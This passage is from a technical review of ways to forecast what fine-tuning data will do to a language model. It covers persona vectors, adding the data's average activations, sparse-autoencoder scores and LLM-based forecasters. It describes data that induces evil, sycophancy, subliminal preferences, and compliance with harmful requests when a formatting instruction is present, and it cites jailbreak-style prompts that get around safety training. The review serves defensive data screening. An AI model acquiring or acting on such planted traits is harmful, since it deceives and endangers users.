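Training on the crime novels teaches the model little because the answers are close to its own, and its activations lie just as far along the vector whenever it discusses murder. Without the subtraction, the crime novels would look like the more dangerous dataset.

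There is also a mathematical reason to use the model's own answers as the zero point. Averaged over answers sampled from the model, the gradient that training follows is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

So a first training step on the model's own samples moves the model in no particular direction on average. Only experiments can establish whether answers further along $\hat v$ will move the model further towards the trait.

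Generating the model's own answers takes most of the scoring time, because the model writes them one token at a time. Scoring an example means reading one answer and writing another of perhaps the same length. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as reading it, because the program must also work backwards through the network to calculate the weight changes. Scoring a whole dataset therefore takes about two-thirds of the arithmetic of one full-parameter training pass over it.

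Most of the savings therefore come from scoring only a sample. If the differences for individual examples have a standard deviation of 3, the mean of 400 random examples has a standard error of $3/\sqrt{400} = 0.15$, which is small enough to distinguish the two datasets in the table. But a sample of that size can easily miss a rare group of bad examples.

Preference data consist of prompts with two answers each, one marked as better. The rejected answer can replace the model's own, so the model doesn't need to generate any. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, ranked 378,341 such pairs by their activations in 12 hours on one H100 chip, for about $30. Having a language model judge the same pairs cost about $500.

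### Evidence from before and after training

*Persona Vectors* mainly studied two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Some of its datasets displayed a trait openly. Others covered a particular field, such as medical advice or school maths problems, and came in versions with correct answers, milder errors and worse errors. Training on the incorrect maths solutions made models express all three traits.

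The first of the team's two claims is about models that have already been fine-tuned. The team measured how far fine-tuning had shifted each model's activations along a persona vector and compared this with how strongly the model showed the trait afterward. The correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. Measuring the shift is useful for monitoring a model during or after training, but it can't help anyone decide whether to start, because there is no shift to measure before training.

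The other claim is that the projection difference, calculated from the data and the model before fine-tuning, predicts how strongly the model will show the trait afterwards. It predicted well which of the team's datasets would induce which traits. The team also tested it on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. They scored individual conversations, then fine-tuned separate models on high-scoring, low-scoring and randomly selected ones. The high-scoring conversations produced more of the trait than the random ones, and the low-scoring ones usually produced less. This held even after a language model had removed every conversation it judged to show the trait openly, so the activations carried information that the judge had missed.

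The experiment supports scoring individual examples only as a way to sort them in bulk. The team measured the effect of flagged conversations in groups, so the results don't show that any particular one would do harm.

It also compared extremes, as did the experiments with purpose-built datasets, and a wide spread like this inflates a correlation. If the relation is linear and the scatter around the line stays the same, a correlation $r$ shrinks to

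$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

when the spread of projection differences shrinks by a factor $u$. A correlation of 0.9 becomes 0.38 if the developer's datasets vary only a fifth as much as the experimental ones.

Narrow datasets may make the correlation for finished models look stronger too. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned for research purposes, including some with emergent misalignment. Changes in their activations on the first few tokens of random web text revealed what they had been trained on. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed this trace. Ordinary fine-tuning datasets tend to be mixtures, so they may leave fainter shifts that are harder to interpret.

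### Traits nobody thought to extract

A persona vector measures only the trait that someone chose to look for, so it can miss behaviour that few people would think to describe. Xiao and Aranguri found such behaviour in OLMo 2, an open model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses preference data to train a model to favour the better answer in each pair. After DPO, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added an innocuous formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. It did so in 7.6% of its answers on their test prompts, compared with almost none before DPO.

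Xiao and Aranguri found the behaviour by comparing two sets of vectors. For each preference pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the chosen answer's. For each ordinary user prompt, they subtracted the activations for the old model's answer from those for the new model's answer, using the old model to compute both. They then grouped the prompts and pairs whose vectors pointed the same way and inspected the groups by hand. One group contained harmful requests that the new model now answered, alongside preference pairs in which the chosen answer complied with the request.

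Retraining confirmed the connection. Removing the 30,000 pairs that best matched the behaviour lowered the rate of harmful answers to 2.9%, compared with 6.7% when 30,000 random pairs were removed. The activation method's advantage over reading the text depended on how many pairs were removed. With 3,000 removed, it lowered the rate only to 5.1%, while filtering by a language model's toxicity ratings lowered it to 3.5%.

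This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because it shows that activations from the model before fine-tuning can be used to identify the data responsible for a behaviour. But the search requires answers from the fine-tuned model, so it can only explain a run after it has finished.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) make forecasts without naming the traits first. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a small number of active features, many of which people can interpret. For example, a feature might respond to refusals or to discussion of religion. They trained the autoencoder on a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B and ran it over Dolci, a preference dataset used to train OLMo models.

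They first grouped features that tend to appear together, and then grouped the preference pairs by the topics that came up in either answer. For each pair $i$ and feature group $m$, they calculated $u_{i,m}$, which is positive if the features appear more in the chosen answer and negative if they appear more in the rejected one. Finally they compared each group of pairs $B_k$ with the rest of the data:

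$$\Delta_{k,m} = \mathbb{E}_{i \in B_k}[u_{i,m}] - \mathbb{E}_{i \notin B_k}[u_{i,m}]$$

Suppose the average for refusal features is −0.30 among pairs about dangerous chemicals and 0.05 elsewhere. The difference of −0.35 suggests that training will make the model refuse less on that topic. Subtracting the average for the rest of the data corrects for features that are more common in chosen answers on every topic, perhaps only because chosen answers are longer.

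After training, the predicted changes in feature groups accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes ($R^2$ = 0.9). The method had flagged pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model did worse on standard tests of resistance to such requests. A second version, which made predictions for particular kinds of prompt, was less accurate ($R^2$ = 0.58). It still found some odd behaviours that increased after training, including flattery towards users who had speculative physics theories and adding links to answers on sensitive topics. Many of the prompt groups it uses each make up only about 0.1% of the data.

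These impressive results concern which features change within one run. They don't show that a developer could use the method to identify which of several datasets will do the most damage. Bhalla and colleagues also measured the changes on prompts from Dolci itself, where the effects of training on Dolci should be clearest. The signal may be much weaker on unrelated prompts. When *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to small models with planted quirks, background noise left little usable signal on prompts unrelated to the quirk. People also chose the physics and link examples after browsing the results, so it's unclear how many equally plausible warnings would have been false alarms.

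Even a named trait may be impossible to extract. Zeng, Emami and Choi tried 53 traits on two models. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b refused to write any evil answers, so they had none to average for the positive side of the subtraction. They instead used the vector from a fine-tuned variant of the model. Safety training can therefore block the standard procedure for the traits that a safety team most wants to measure.

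### Traits that move together

Persona vectors for different traits aren't independent. *PERSONA* (2026) reports strongly negative cosine similarities between vectors for opposite traits, as expected, but also some correlations between traits that are supposed to be separate. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites.) If the vectors for "impolite" and "evil" have a cosine similarity of 0.6, a dataset that moves activations only along "impolite", by 2 units, will also register 1.2 units on "evil". A developer who had only the "evil" vector would mistake the shift toward impoliteness for a shift toward evil.

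A vector for one trait can also pick up others. In the *Persona Vectors* experiments with finished models, the shift along one trait's vector correlated at between 0.34 and 0.86 with the expression of other traits. Correlations were higher when the vector matched the trait, but the upper end of that range suggests that each vector partly detects general bad behaviour. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) ran answers from before and after fine-tuning through the original model. The later answers had moved 2.4 standard deviations towards "impolite", 2.1 towards "apathetic", 1.6 towards "humorous" and 1.5 towards "evil". It seems more likely that the model had become blunter, and that several vectors picked this up, than that it had become both more evil and more humorous.

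The same study found that some vectors measure traits much better than others. The "impolite" vector distinguished contemptuous answers from the rest with an AUROC of 0.98. The "sycophantic" vector, used in reverse to find answers that pushed back against the user, scored 0.57, barely better than chance. Although both vectors came from the same procedure, a developer who used the sycophantic one to screen data for flattery could learn very little.

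A vector can pass a steering test and still be a poor measure of a trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors at different stages of pre-training the open model OLMo 3. The earliest usable vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, yet they could still steer the finished chat model towards the trait. At that similarity, moving one unit along the final direction moves only 0.3 units along the early one, and most of the movement measured along the early vector could come from something else. They also found that different ways of prompting for a trait produced vectors that captured different aspects of it. A forecast can therefore depend on the wording of the instructions.

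Narrower features may reduce overlap. Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop a model from learning formatting habits such as bold type, tables and emoji. When they used a linear probe (a simple classifier on activations) to identify one habit in the data, removing that habit also reduced the others, as if the probe had learned to detect fancy formatting in general. Sparse-autoencoder features affected the other habits less. They also removed less of the intended habit, probably because each feature covered only some of the contexts where that habit appears.

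### From the training data to new questions

The projection difference is an average over training prompts, but developers usually care about behaviour on other prompts. A model trained on bad financial advice may respond badly to one unrelated question and well to the next. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) asked in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* whether the model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could explain these differences.

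One experiment used two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters that had been fine-tuned with LoRA on risky financial advice or insecure code. The test questions were 1,414 ordinary user questions and 320 about harmful subjects. For each question, the activations from before the narrow fine-tuning were projected onto 150 random directions, and the results were squared. A regression used these 150 numbers to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers would be, on a scale from 0 to 100. On held-out questions, it explained between 22% and 52% of the variation. Always predicting the average score gave a typical error of 24 to 27 points, and the regression reduced this by 3 to 8 points.

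So the untrained model's activations contain some information about where misbehaviour will appear. But the regression was fitted to scores from the finished run, and its inputs describe only the questions and the original model. Because those inputs don't change with the dataset, it would predict the same scores for a model trained on correct financial advice as for one trained on risky advice. It is better suited to reducing the testing needed after a run. A developer could score a few hundred answers and use the regression to choose which other questions to check.

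*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) offers another possible bridge. It compares how often fine-tuned models show a trait on the kind of prompt they were trained on ($p_{\text{in}}$) and on other kinds ($p_{\text{out}}$). The two rates often follow a straight line after a probit transformation, which converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = \alpha\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}) + \beta$$

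With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = -1$, a model that shows the trait on 84% of familiar prompts would show it on 50% of the others, and a model that shows it on 50% of familiar prompts would show it on 16% of the others. In principle, a developer could use the projection difference to predict the rate on familiar prompts, then use the line to convert that into a rate on the others. They would need completed runs to estimate the line, and errors from both steps would add up.

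### Changes that the projection cannot register

A projection discards everything perpendicular to the chosen direction. In the two-component example, a dataset that shifted the activations by (−4, 3) would have moved them 5 units, as far as the distance between evil and harmless answers, but its projection on (0.6, 0.8) is −2.4 + 2.4 = 0. This is a much bigger problem with real activations. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/64 with any given vector, so a large shift can have almost no projection on a single persona vector. A low projection difference is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is safe overall. Injecting the data's average activations into the model is one way to avoid choosing a direction in advance.

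A projection could miss subliminal learning for this reason. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) shows that a model can pick up another model's liking for an animal from faithful paraphrases of unrelated text. Preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points with unrelated text and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference. A projection might still detect such data if the wording shifts the activations towards the trait, and the filtered LMSYS conversations suggest that this sometimes happens. But the signal could equally be spread over many directions that no trait description would identify. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) finds that a related method, tracing the trait to individual training examples and removing them, does not work reliably.

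The projection difference also does not reflect how the developer trains the model. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the same financial data with different learning-rate schedules. The runs that fitted the training data more closely were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.84 between training loss and alignment on the questions about harmful subjects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models usually learn the intended task before they become misaligned. For models available only through a company's fine-tuning service, lowering the learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

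## Imitating fine-tuning without changing the weights

A persona vector can only detect a trait that someone thought to extract. Two other methods start from the training data and don't require choosing a trait in advance. One adds a summary of the data to the original model's activations and tests how the model then behaves. The other puts training examples in the prompt and records which internal features respond. Neither method changes any weights, so the developer has to run the model but not train it.

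### Adding the data's average activations

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang and colleagues call their method Manipulating Data Features (MDF). The untrained model reads each training example, and the program records the activations $h_i^{(l)}$ at every layer $l$ for the example's last token. The last token is a natural choice because a language model reads from left to right, so only the activations there can reflect the whole example. The program then averages over the $n$ examples:

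$$\bar h^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{(l)}$$

While the model answers a test question, the program adds a multiple of this average to the activations $a^{(l)}$ at every layer:

$$\tilde a^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \alpha\,\bar h^{(l)}$$

The forecast is the share of answers that show the behaviour, such as naming the panda as a favourite animal. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how strongly the data influence the model, and $\alpha = 0$ gives the model before fine-tuning.

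The hope is that data which would teach a preference leave a trace of it in the activations, and that adding the average activation amplifies this trace. Wang's team found some evidence for the trace. They took 200 examples from a dataset that induces a liking for New York City and 200 from a neutral one, and converted the activations at several positions into next-word probabilities. "New York City" was about equally probable in both sets at the start of the examples, but became more probable in the biased set further into the text.

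MDF was faster than LoRA training on Qwen3-14B, taking 449 seconds rather than 2,519 for the panda data and 459 rather than 1,708 for the New York data. This advantage could disappear if the MDF times cover only one value of $\alpha$, because trying six values would then take about as long as the panda training run.

### MDF's forecasts and the actual results

The next table gives the share of Qwen3-14B's answers that named each target, before training, as forecast by MDF and after training.

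| Target | Before | Forecast | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The Reagan forecast had the right direction but missed most of the effect, and the New York forecast had the wrong direction. The root-mean-square error over the four forecasts was 55 points, compared with 58 points for forecasting no change.

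MDF looks better if we rank the changes and ignore their size. The forecast changes were +12.6 points for Reagan, +12.4 for pandas, +7.6 for the UK and +7.2 for New York, which is the same order as the actual changes. But the forecasts for Reagan and pandas are only 0.2 points apart, and those for the UK and New York only 0.4. All the rates are multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests 500 answers per rate, so these gaps would be one answer and two answers.

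The Reagan and panda results also show that rescaling the forecasts wouldn't make them accurate. The forecast changes were nearly equal, but the actual changes were +89.0 points for Reagan and +16.6 for panda. Both runs used the same model, LoRA rank, learning rate and number of passes over the data, so no single multiplier could correct both forecasts.

The New York result is odd because training on the neutral data also lowered the rate, from 75.8% to 0.8%. Compared with that run, the biased data slightly increased the preference. Something common to both runs must have suppressed the answer, and MDF did not predict the drop in either case. Possibly the test counted mentions in the model's reasoning as well as in its final answer, and training on very short answers made the model reason less.

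As a control, adding random vectors lowered all four rates to below 2%, so the forecast increases don't come from just any disturbance of the activations. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, MDF again forecast an increase in the preference for pandas but underestimated it, predicting 23.2% when the actual figure was 63.4%.

Wang and colleagues also forecast how often Qwen3-14B would comply with 200 prompts designed to get around its safety training. Before fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe answers 40.75% of the time.

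| Training data | Examples | Forecast | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, some about safety | 100 | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| Instructions, none about safety | 100 | 52.10% | 44.85% |
| Secure code | 6,000 | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure code | 6,000 | 44.85% | 45.40% |

The Spearman correlation between forecast and outcome is −0.6. This is weak evidence that the forecasts are worse than guesses, since with only four datasets a random order would do at least this badly about one time in five. The root-mean-square error is 4.7 points, the same as for a forecast of no change.

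MDF correctly ranked the two instruction datasets against each other, and the two code datasets, but got every comparison between instructions and code wrong. The amount of data may explain this, because MDF takes an average, which doesn't reflect whether a dataset has 100 examples or 6,000. Its forecasts were too high for both small datasets and too low for both large ones. For the same reason, MDF gives the same forecast for one pass over the data as for ten, and for LoRA as for full-parameter fine-tuning.

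### The choice of coefficient

Wang and colleagues tried coefficients from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. According to the appendix, they looked for the strongest expression of the behaviour at which the model still writes coherently, and the published results for the instruction datasets fit that description. If they had instead chosen the result closest to the known outcome, these numbers wouldn't be forecasts. The table gives the rate of unsafe answers at each coefficient.

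| Training data | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some about safety | 48.00% | 46.00% | 40.75% | 43.25% | 47.25% | 0.50% | 41.85% |
| None about safety | 40.35% | 41.00% | 40.75% | 46.90% | 52.10% | 1.10% | 44.85% |

For both datasets, the reported forecast is the highest rate at any positive coefficient. This rule doesn't use the result of the training run, but it assumes that training will increase the behaviour. Since $\alpha = 0$ reproduces the untrained model, the highest rate can't be lower than the starting rate. So MDF could not have forecast the fall in the preference for New York, whatever the activations contained. The team also counted a forecast as no change if it was within a threshold of the starting rate, and the threshold varied by model and task.

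A developer could instead fit the coefficient and threshold to some completed runs, then fix both before forecasting a new run. A coefficient of 1 would have been off by 1.4 and 2.1 points on the two instruction datasets, compared with the reported errors of 5.4 and 7.3. But choosing 1 because it fits these two results would repeat the mistake of fitting the coefficient to the results it is supposed to predict. A coefficient of 1 would also leave the Reagan forecast between 15.4% and 18.8%, depending on how many examples were averaged.

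A larger coefficient can't solve the Reagan problem, because the model starts to produce repetitive nonsense at around 3. The highest rate in the published Reagan results was 22.0%, less than a quarter of the actual 98.4%. Averaging 256 examples instead of four barely changed the forecast, which means MDF needs very little compute but suggests that it captures something common to all the examples. The datasets were also uniform. In a mixture where only a few examples carry the trait, the average would contain much less of it.

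In the first row of the table, subtracting the data's average raised the rate of unsafe answers about as much as adding it did. If the average pointed towards unsafe behaviour, subtracting it should have made the model safer. The forecast increase for that dataset may therefore come more from disrupting the model's safety training than from anything the model would learn from the data. The Reagan results don't have this problem, because negative coefficients lowered the preference.

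### Which abilities will change

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, forecast how fine-tuning a model on one subject will change its ability on others. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features, and in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. They assume that examples in the prompt change many of the same features as fine-tuning on those examples would.

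Write $h_j(x)$ for the activity of feature $j$ when the untrained model reads a question $x$, and $h_j(C, x)$ for its activity when worked examples $C$ from the training data come first. The method keeps the $N$ features that change most on average:

$$D_N = \text{Top}_N\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\left(h_j(C, x) - h_j(x)\right)^2\right]$$

It then measures how much questions $\tilde x$ from another subject involve these features. The simpler version of the transferability score adds up their activity:

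$$\text{STS}_{\text{act}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\sum_{j \in D_N} h_j(\tilde x)$$

The other version gives the model worked examples $\tilde C$ from the new subject and adds up how much the same features change:

$$\text{STS}_{\text{ICL}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\sum_{j \in D_N}\left(h_j(\tilde C, \tilde x) - h_j(\tilde x)\right)^2$$

Suppose that worked maths solutions mainly change the features for algebra and unit conversion. Suppose also that engineering questions activate these features at 3.0 and 2.0, while law questions activate them at 0.2 and 0.1. A simple score that adds the two activations is 5.0 for engineering and 0.3 for law, so the forecast is that fine-tuning on maths will affect engineering more.

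In the main experiment, the team fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on LIMO, a set of 817 maths problems with detailed solutions. They then tested the models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions in 14 subjects. They used two LIMO solutions to choose 100 features, and five worked examples per subject for the second version of the score. The table gives Pearson correlations between the score and the actual size of the change in accuracy.

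| Score | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Change with examples | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The second version was more consistent. When the team fine-tuned Qwen on other data, the second version's correlation was 0.77 for programming problems and 0.71 for conversations about health.

These correlations probably overstate how well the score would work in practice. Zhang and colleagues tested it on four subjects, chosen for having the largest and smallest actual changes. Leaving out the middle makes a correlation look stronger, and a developer couldn't choose subjects this way before training. If they used only four subjects in total, a correlation of at least 0.78 in either direction would occur by chance about 22% of the time. If they used four from each end, that would fall to about 2%.

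The score also predicts the size of a change but not its direction. That matters little for LIMO, because accuracy fell in nearly every subject. On a dataset that helped some subjects and hurt others, a high score could mean a large gain or a large loss.

On Qwen, the transferability score had a correlation of 0.79 with the changes, higher than the baselines Zhang's team tried. Comparing the model's activations before and after fine-tuning gave 0.61, even though this requires the fine-tuned model. The similarity between the training data and the test subject gave 0.11, and the activity of the model's raw activations gave 0.03.

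Past results from other models may give a developer a stronger baseline. Zhang and colleagues published the changes for all three models, and engineering fell most in each, by 9 to 12 points. Across the 13 subjects with values for every model, the sizes of Qwen's changes have a correlation of 0.77 with Llama's and 0.71 with Gemma's. A developer who had already trained Llama on LIMO could therefore have forecast Qwen's results about as well as the score did, without a sparse autoencoder and on unselected subjects. Much of this agreement comes from engineering, and the correlation between Llama and Qwen drops to 0.47 when it is excluded. The score would be most useful for a dataset that nobody has yet tried on a similar model.

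One possible use is deciding what to add to the training data to protect other abilities. Zhang's team added 220 engineering and law questions to LIMO, with answers from the model before fine-tuning, in proportion to the two subjects' scores. The fine-tuned model performed similarly well on both subjects, and its maths accuracy was 80.1%, compared with 81.3% for LIMO alone and 74.7% before training. The team chose engineering and law because they knew these had changed most and least, which makes the test a favourable one.

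The method failed when the team first tried it on reinforcement learning. After they trained Qwen on maths problems, the score correlated only weakly with the changes in accuracy. With reference solutions in the prompt, the method had identified fewer of the features that training changed, probably because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, which may look quite different from the reference solutions. The correlation was strong again when the team took the most-changed features from the trained model instead. That version needs the trained model, so it can save some testing after a run but can't help anyone decide whether to start one.

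### Whether training acts like an added vector

MDF assumes that training has roughly the same effect as adding a constant vector to the activations. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that adding a constant vector at a layer is the same as changing the layer's bias, a set of constants that the layer adds to its output. So some change to the weights always has exactly the same effect as the vector, but it is less clear that fine-tuning makes this kind of change.

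LoRA sometimes acts much like a fixed vector added to a model's activations. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) studied LoRA-tuned models that had to infer facts that their training data only implied. It measured what LoRA added to the activations at 40 tokens, half from the training data and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The 40 vectors nearly all lay along the same line. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), adding trained vectors to a model improved its maths almost as much as full reinforcement learning did, although LoRA was needed to close the remaining gap.

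The vectors in the maths experiment came from training, so they show that a suitable vector exists, but a forecaster has to find one without training. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) come closer to doing so in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They measured how a teacher's activations change when its prompt tells it to love an animal, then added that change as a vector to the untrained model's activations. Across 16 animals, the vector's effect on the untrained model correlated at 0.75 with the preference that a student later learned from the teacher's numbers. Preferences for the four animals whose vectors had no effect did not transfer at all.

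This is good evidence that a vector can predict subliminal learning, but Blank's team got theirs from the teacher's prompt. A developer who has only the dataset must estimate it from the text, as MDF tries to do, and the average activation is a questionable estimate. Let $h$ be the final activation before the model predicts a token, $U$ the matrix that converts it into a score for each possible token, $p$ the resulting probabilities, and $e_y$ a vector with 1 for the training token and 0 for all others. The change in $h$ that lowers the loss fastest points in the direction

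$$-\nabla_h L = U^\top(e_y - p)$$

How much a training example changes the model depends on the model's error, $e_y - p$. An example that the model already predicts almost perfectly changes it very little, but MDF's average counts that example as much as any other. The projection difference reduces this problem by subtracting the activations for the model's own answers. MDF makes no such subtraction, but its forecasts for the neutral datasets still stayed within the threshold for no change.

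Blank's results also show the limits of a single vector. Removing the student's shift along the learned direction removed more than half of the trait, but not all. The peacock vector had a strong effect on the untrained model, yet the student needed ten passes over the data to learn a preference for peacocks, having learned none after two. The training algorithm also mattered. The student picked up the trait with Adam, the usual choice, which scales the step for each weight separately, but not with plain gradient descent, which fitted the data about as well.

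The effect of training can also depend on a few words in the prompt. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that named the student ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 0.9% when the prompt named it Qwen. In other students, which were trained with the Qwen prompt, applying LoRA only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the preference. MDF adds the same vector whatever the prompt contains, so it can't reproduce this dependence on the prompt.

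### Whether examples in the prompt act like training

The transferability score rests on the idea that examples should have similar effects in the prompt and in training. This idea has some theoretical support. Several researchers have argued that when a model learns from examples in its prompt, its attention layers carry out something like the gradient descent used in training.

Zhang and colleagues' own evidence is encouraging but incomplete. Of the 100 features that LIMO solutions in the prompt changed most, 57 were also among the 100 that fine-tuning changed most. A random choice of 100 from the autoencoder's 28,672 features would include fewer than one of them on average. But the top 100 features accounted for only 25% of the total change from fine-tuning.

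*IA2* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2025) tested the idea directly and found that it didn't hold. The team compared the activations of models given a few worked examples in the prompt with those of copies trained on the same examples, while both sets of models answered new questions. The activations were not very similar, especially in the middle layers. This finding may be compatible with the Zhang team's result, because the transferability score squares the changes and so ignores whether a feature became more or less active. Zhang's team also took most of their features from near the end of the model, where Mishra's team found the activations more similar, although features from earlier layers also gave good forecasts.

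Test scores differed as well. Mishra and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B's accuracy on 11 tests when four examples were placed in the prompt and when the model was fine-tuned on them. The two accuracies differed by an average of 11 points, and sometimes the prompt did better, sometimes fine-tuning. On a test of sentiment in film reviews, accuracy was 85% with the prompt and 65% after fine-tuning, while on a test with financial news it was 42% with the prompt and 68% after fine-tuning. Developers normally train on far more than four examples, and results from such small runs vary a lot, so the gap may be smaller for larger datasets. This is difficult to check because a prompt can't hold thousands of examples.

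*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that harmful answers in the prompt can cause broad misbehaviour in some models when the prompt presents the answers as behaviour to continue, but not when it presents them as evidence to consult. A developer who used this method to test for emergent misalignment could therefore get opposite forecasts from the same examples, depending on the wording around them.

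## Asking a language model to forecast from the training data

Developers who fine-tune a model through a company's service don't have access to the model's internals, so they can't use methods that rely on activations. They can still show the training data to another language model and ask it what fine-tuning will do. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen and colleagues tested how well this works using AlignmentForecastBench, a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions.

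### The benchmark

Each question names a target model, a dataset and a failure mode, such as deception or sycophancy. The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make it clearly more prone to that failure. The answers come from fine-tuning runs that covered 17 models, 32 datasets of 1,000 examples each and 16 failure modes, but not every pairing of model and dataset.

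Ten of the datasets each show one failure in one field. In the business dataset, for example, the assistant praises users' bad ideas, and in the history dataset it refuses harmless questions. GPT-4o wrote these answers, and GPT-5 kept only those with an identifiable failure that a safety reviewer probably wouldn't flag. Six more datasets contain correct answers on subjects such as astronomy and law. The other sixteen come from two public collections of real training data, Dolci and UltraChat. Ten of these have failures mixed in, which make up 10% to 50% of the examples.

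Each failure mode has 200 multiple-choice questions, and every question has one misaligned option. The correct forecast is "yes" if the model picks the misaligned options significantly more often after fine-tuning than before, and the increase is larger than harmless fine-tuning would cause.

The 426 test questions cover nine datasets and the five most capable models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Chen's team set aside these models and datasets when fitting their own forecaster, so it had to extrapolate to stronger models and new data at the same time. The answer to 95 of the questions is "yes".

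### Prompting a model for a probability

The simplest forecaster is a language model with a long prompt. The prompt defines the failure mode and gives ten of the multiple-choice questions, 100 training examples and a description of the target model, including how often it already fails. Seventeen frontier models had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Showing two of them more than 100 training examples didn't improve their forecasts.

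Predicting each failure mode from how often it emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs, without using the dataset, does better than any of them, with an AUROC of 0.713.

Chen and colleagues also asked each target model to forecast its own behaviour, because a model might have some information about how training would change it. These self-forecasts scored 0.448, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with only 95 positive cases. The result doesn't show that models lack such information, because the target models were weaker than the other forecasters and may just be worse at forecasting.

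The table compares these results with several attempts to improve on them.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Target model forecasting itself | 0.448 |
| Frontier models, prompted | 0.48–0.65 |
| Inkling, an open model, prompted | 0.553 |
| Inkling trained on its own successful reasoning | 0.542 |
| Inkling trained on the yes-or-no outcomes | 0.682 |
| Three frontier models shown results from weaker models | 0.72–0.76 |
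| GPT-5.6 Sol given four signals | 0.785 |
| The same four signals in a logistic regression | 0.801 |

Training Inkling on outcomes improved its forecasts, but training it on its own reasoning didn't. The team kept only reasoning that led to a good forecast, and Inkling rarely predicted that a failure would emerge. As a result, cases where a failure emerged made up 12% of the reasoning examples, about half their natural share, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning is useless for this task.

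All three frontier models that were given results from weaker models fine-tuned on the same dataset forecast better with them. Without those results, the three had scored between 0.57 and 0.64. Most of the gain came from the first result. But this method requires at least one completed fine-tuning run on the dataset, so it is closer to training a smaller model than to forecasting from the data alone.

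### Combining four signals

The best forecaster divides the work between language models and a logistic regression. One language model, the auditor (GPT-5), samples 100 to 200 examples from the dataset and writes a report of at most 200 words on any bad patterns and how common they are. For the business dataset, it estimated that nearly every answer agreed with the user's premise and that 80% to 90% encouraged trusting gut feeling over evidence. The auditor isn't told the target model or the failure mode, so the same report on a dataset can be used for every model and failure mode.

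A second language model, the reader, then scores the dataset for a given failure mode. Together with statistics from earlier runs and a test of the target model, this gives four signals:

1. The base rate is how often the failure mode emerged in the earlier runs.
2. Coherence is the reader's score, from 0 to 100, for how consistently and deliberately the data push towards this failure mode. The forecaster averages five readings.
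3. Breadth is meant to show how far misbehaviour will spread. It is the dataset's highest coherence score for any of the 16 failure modes.
4. The prior rate is how often the target model picks the misaligned options before fine-tuning.

The logistic regression converts each signal to standard deviations above or below its mean in the training data, and calculates the probability $p$ from

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.97 + 0.96\,z_{\text{base}} - 0.50\,z_{\text{coherence}} + 2.40\,z_{\text{breadth}} - 0.19\,z_{\text{prior}}$$

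If every signal is average, the forecast is 12%. Suppose a dataset is one standard deviation above average on coherence and breadth, and the target model's prior rate is average. The forecast is 71% for a failure mode whose base rate is one standard deviation above average, and 26% for one whose base rate is one standard deviation below.

Breadth is the maximum of the coherence scores, and the two have a correlation of 0.97, so the regression can't reliably separate their effects. The negative weight on coherence therefore doesn't show that data pushing harder towards a failure make that failure less likely. Removing coherence and refitting leaves the AUROC almost unchanged.

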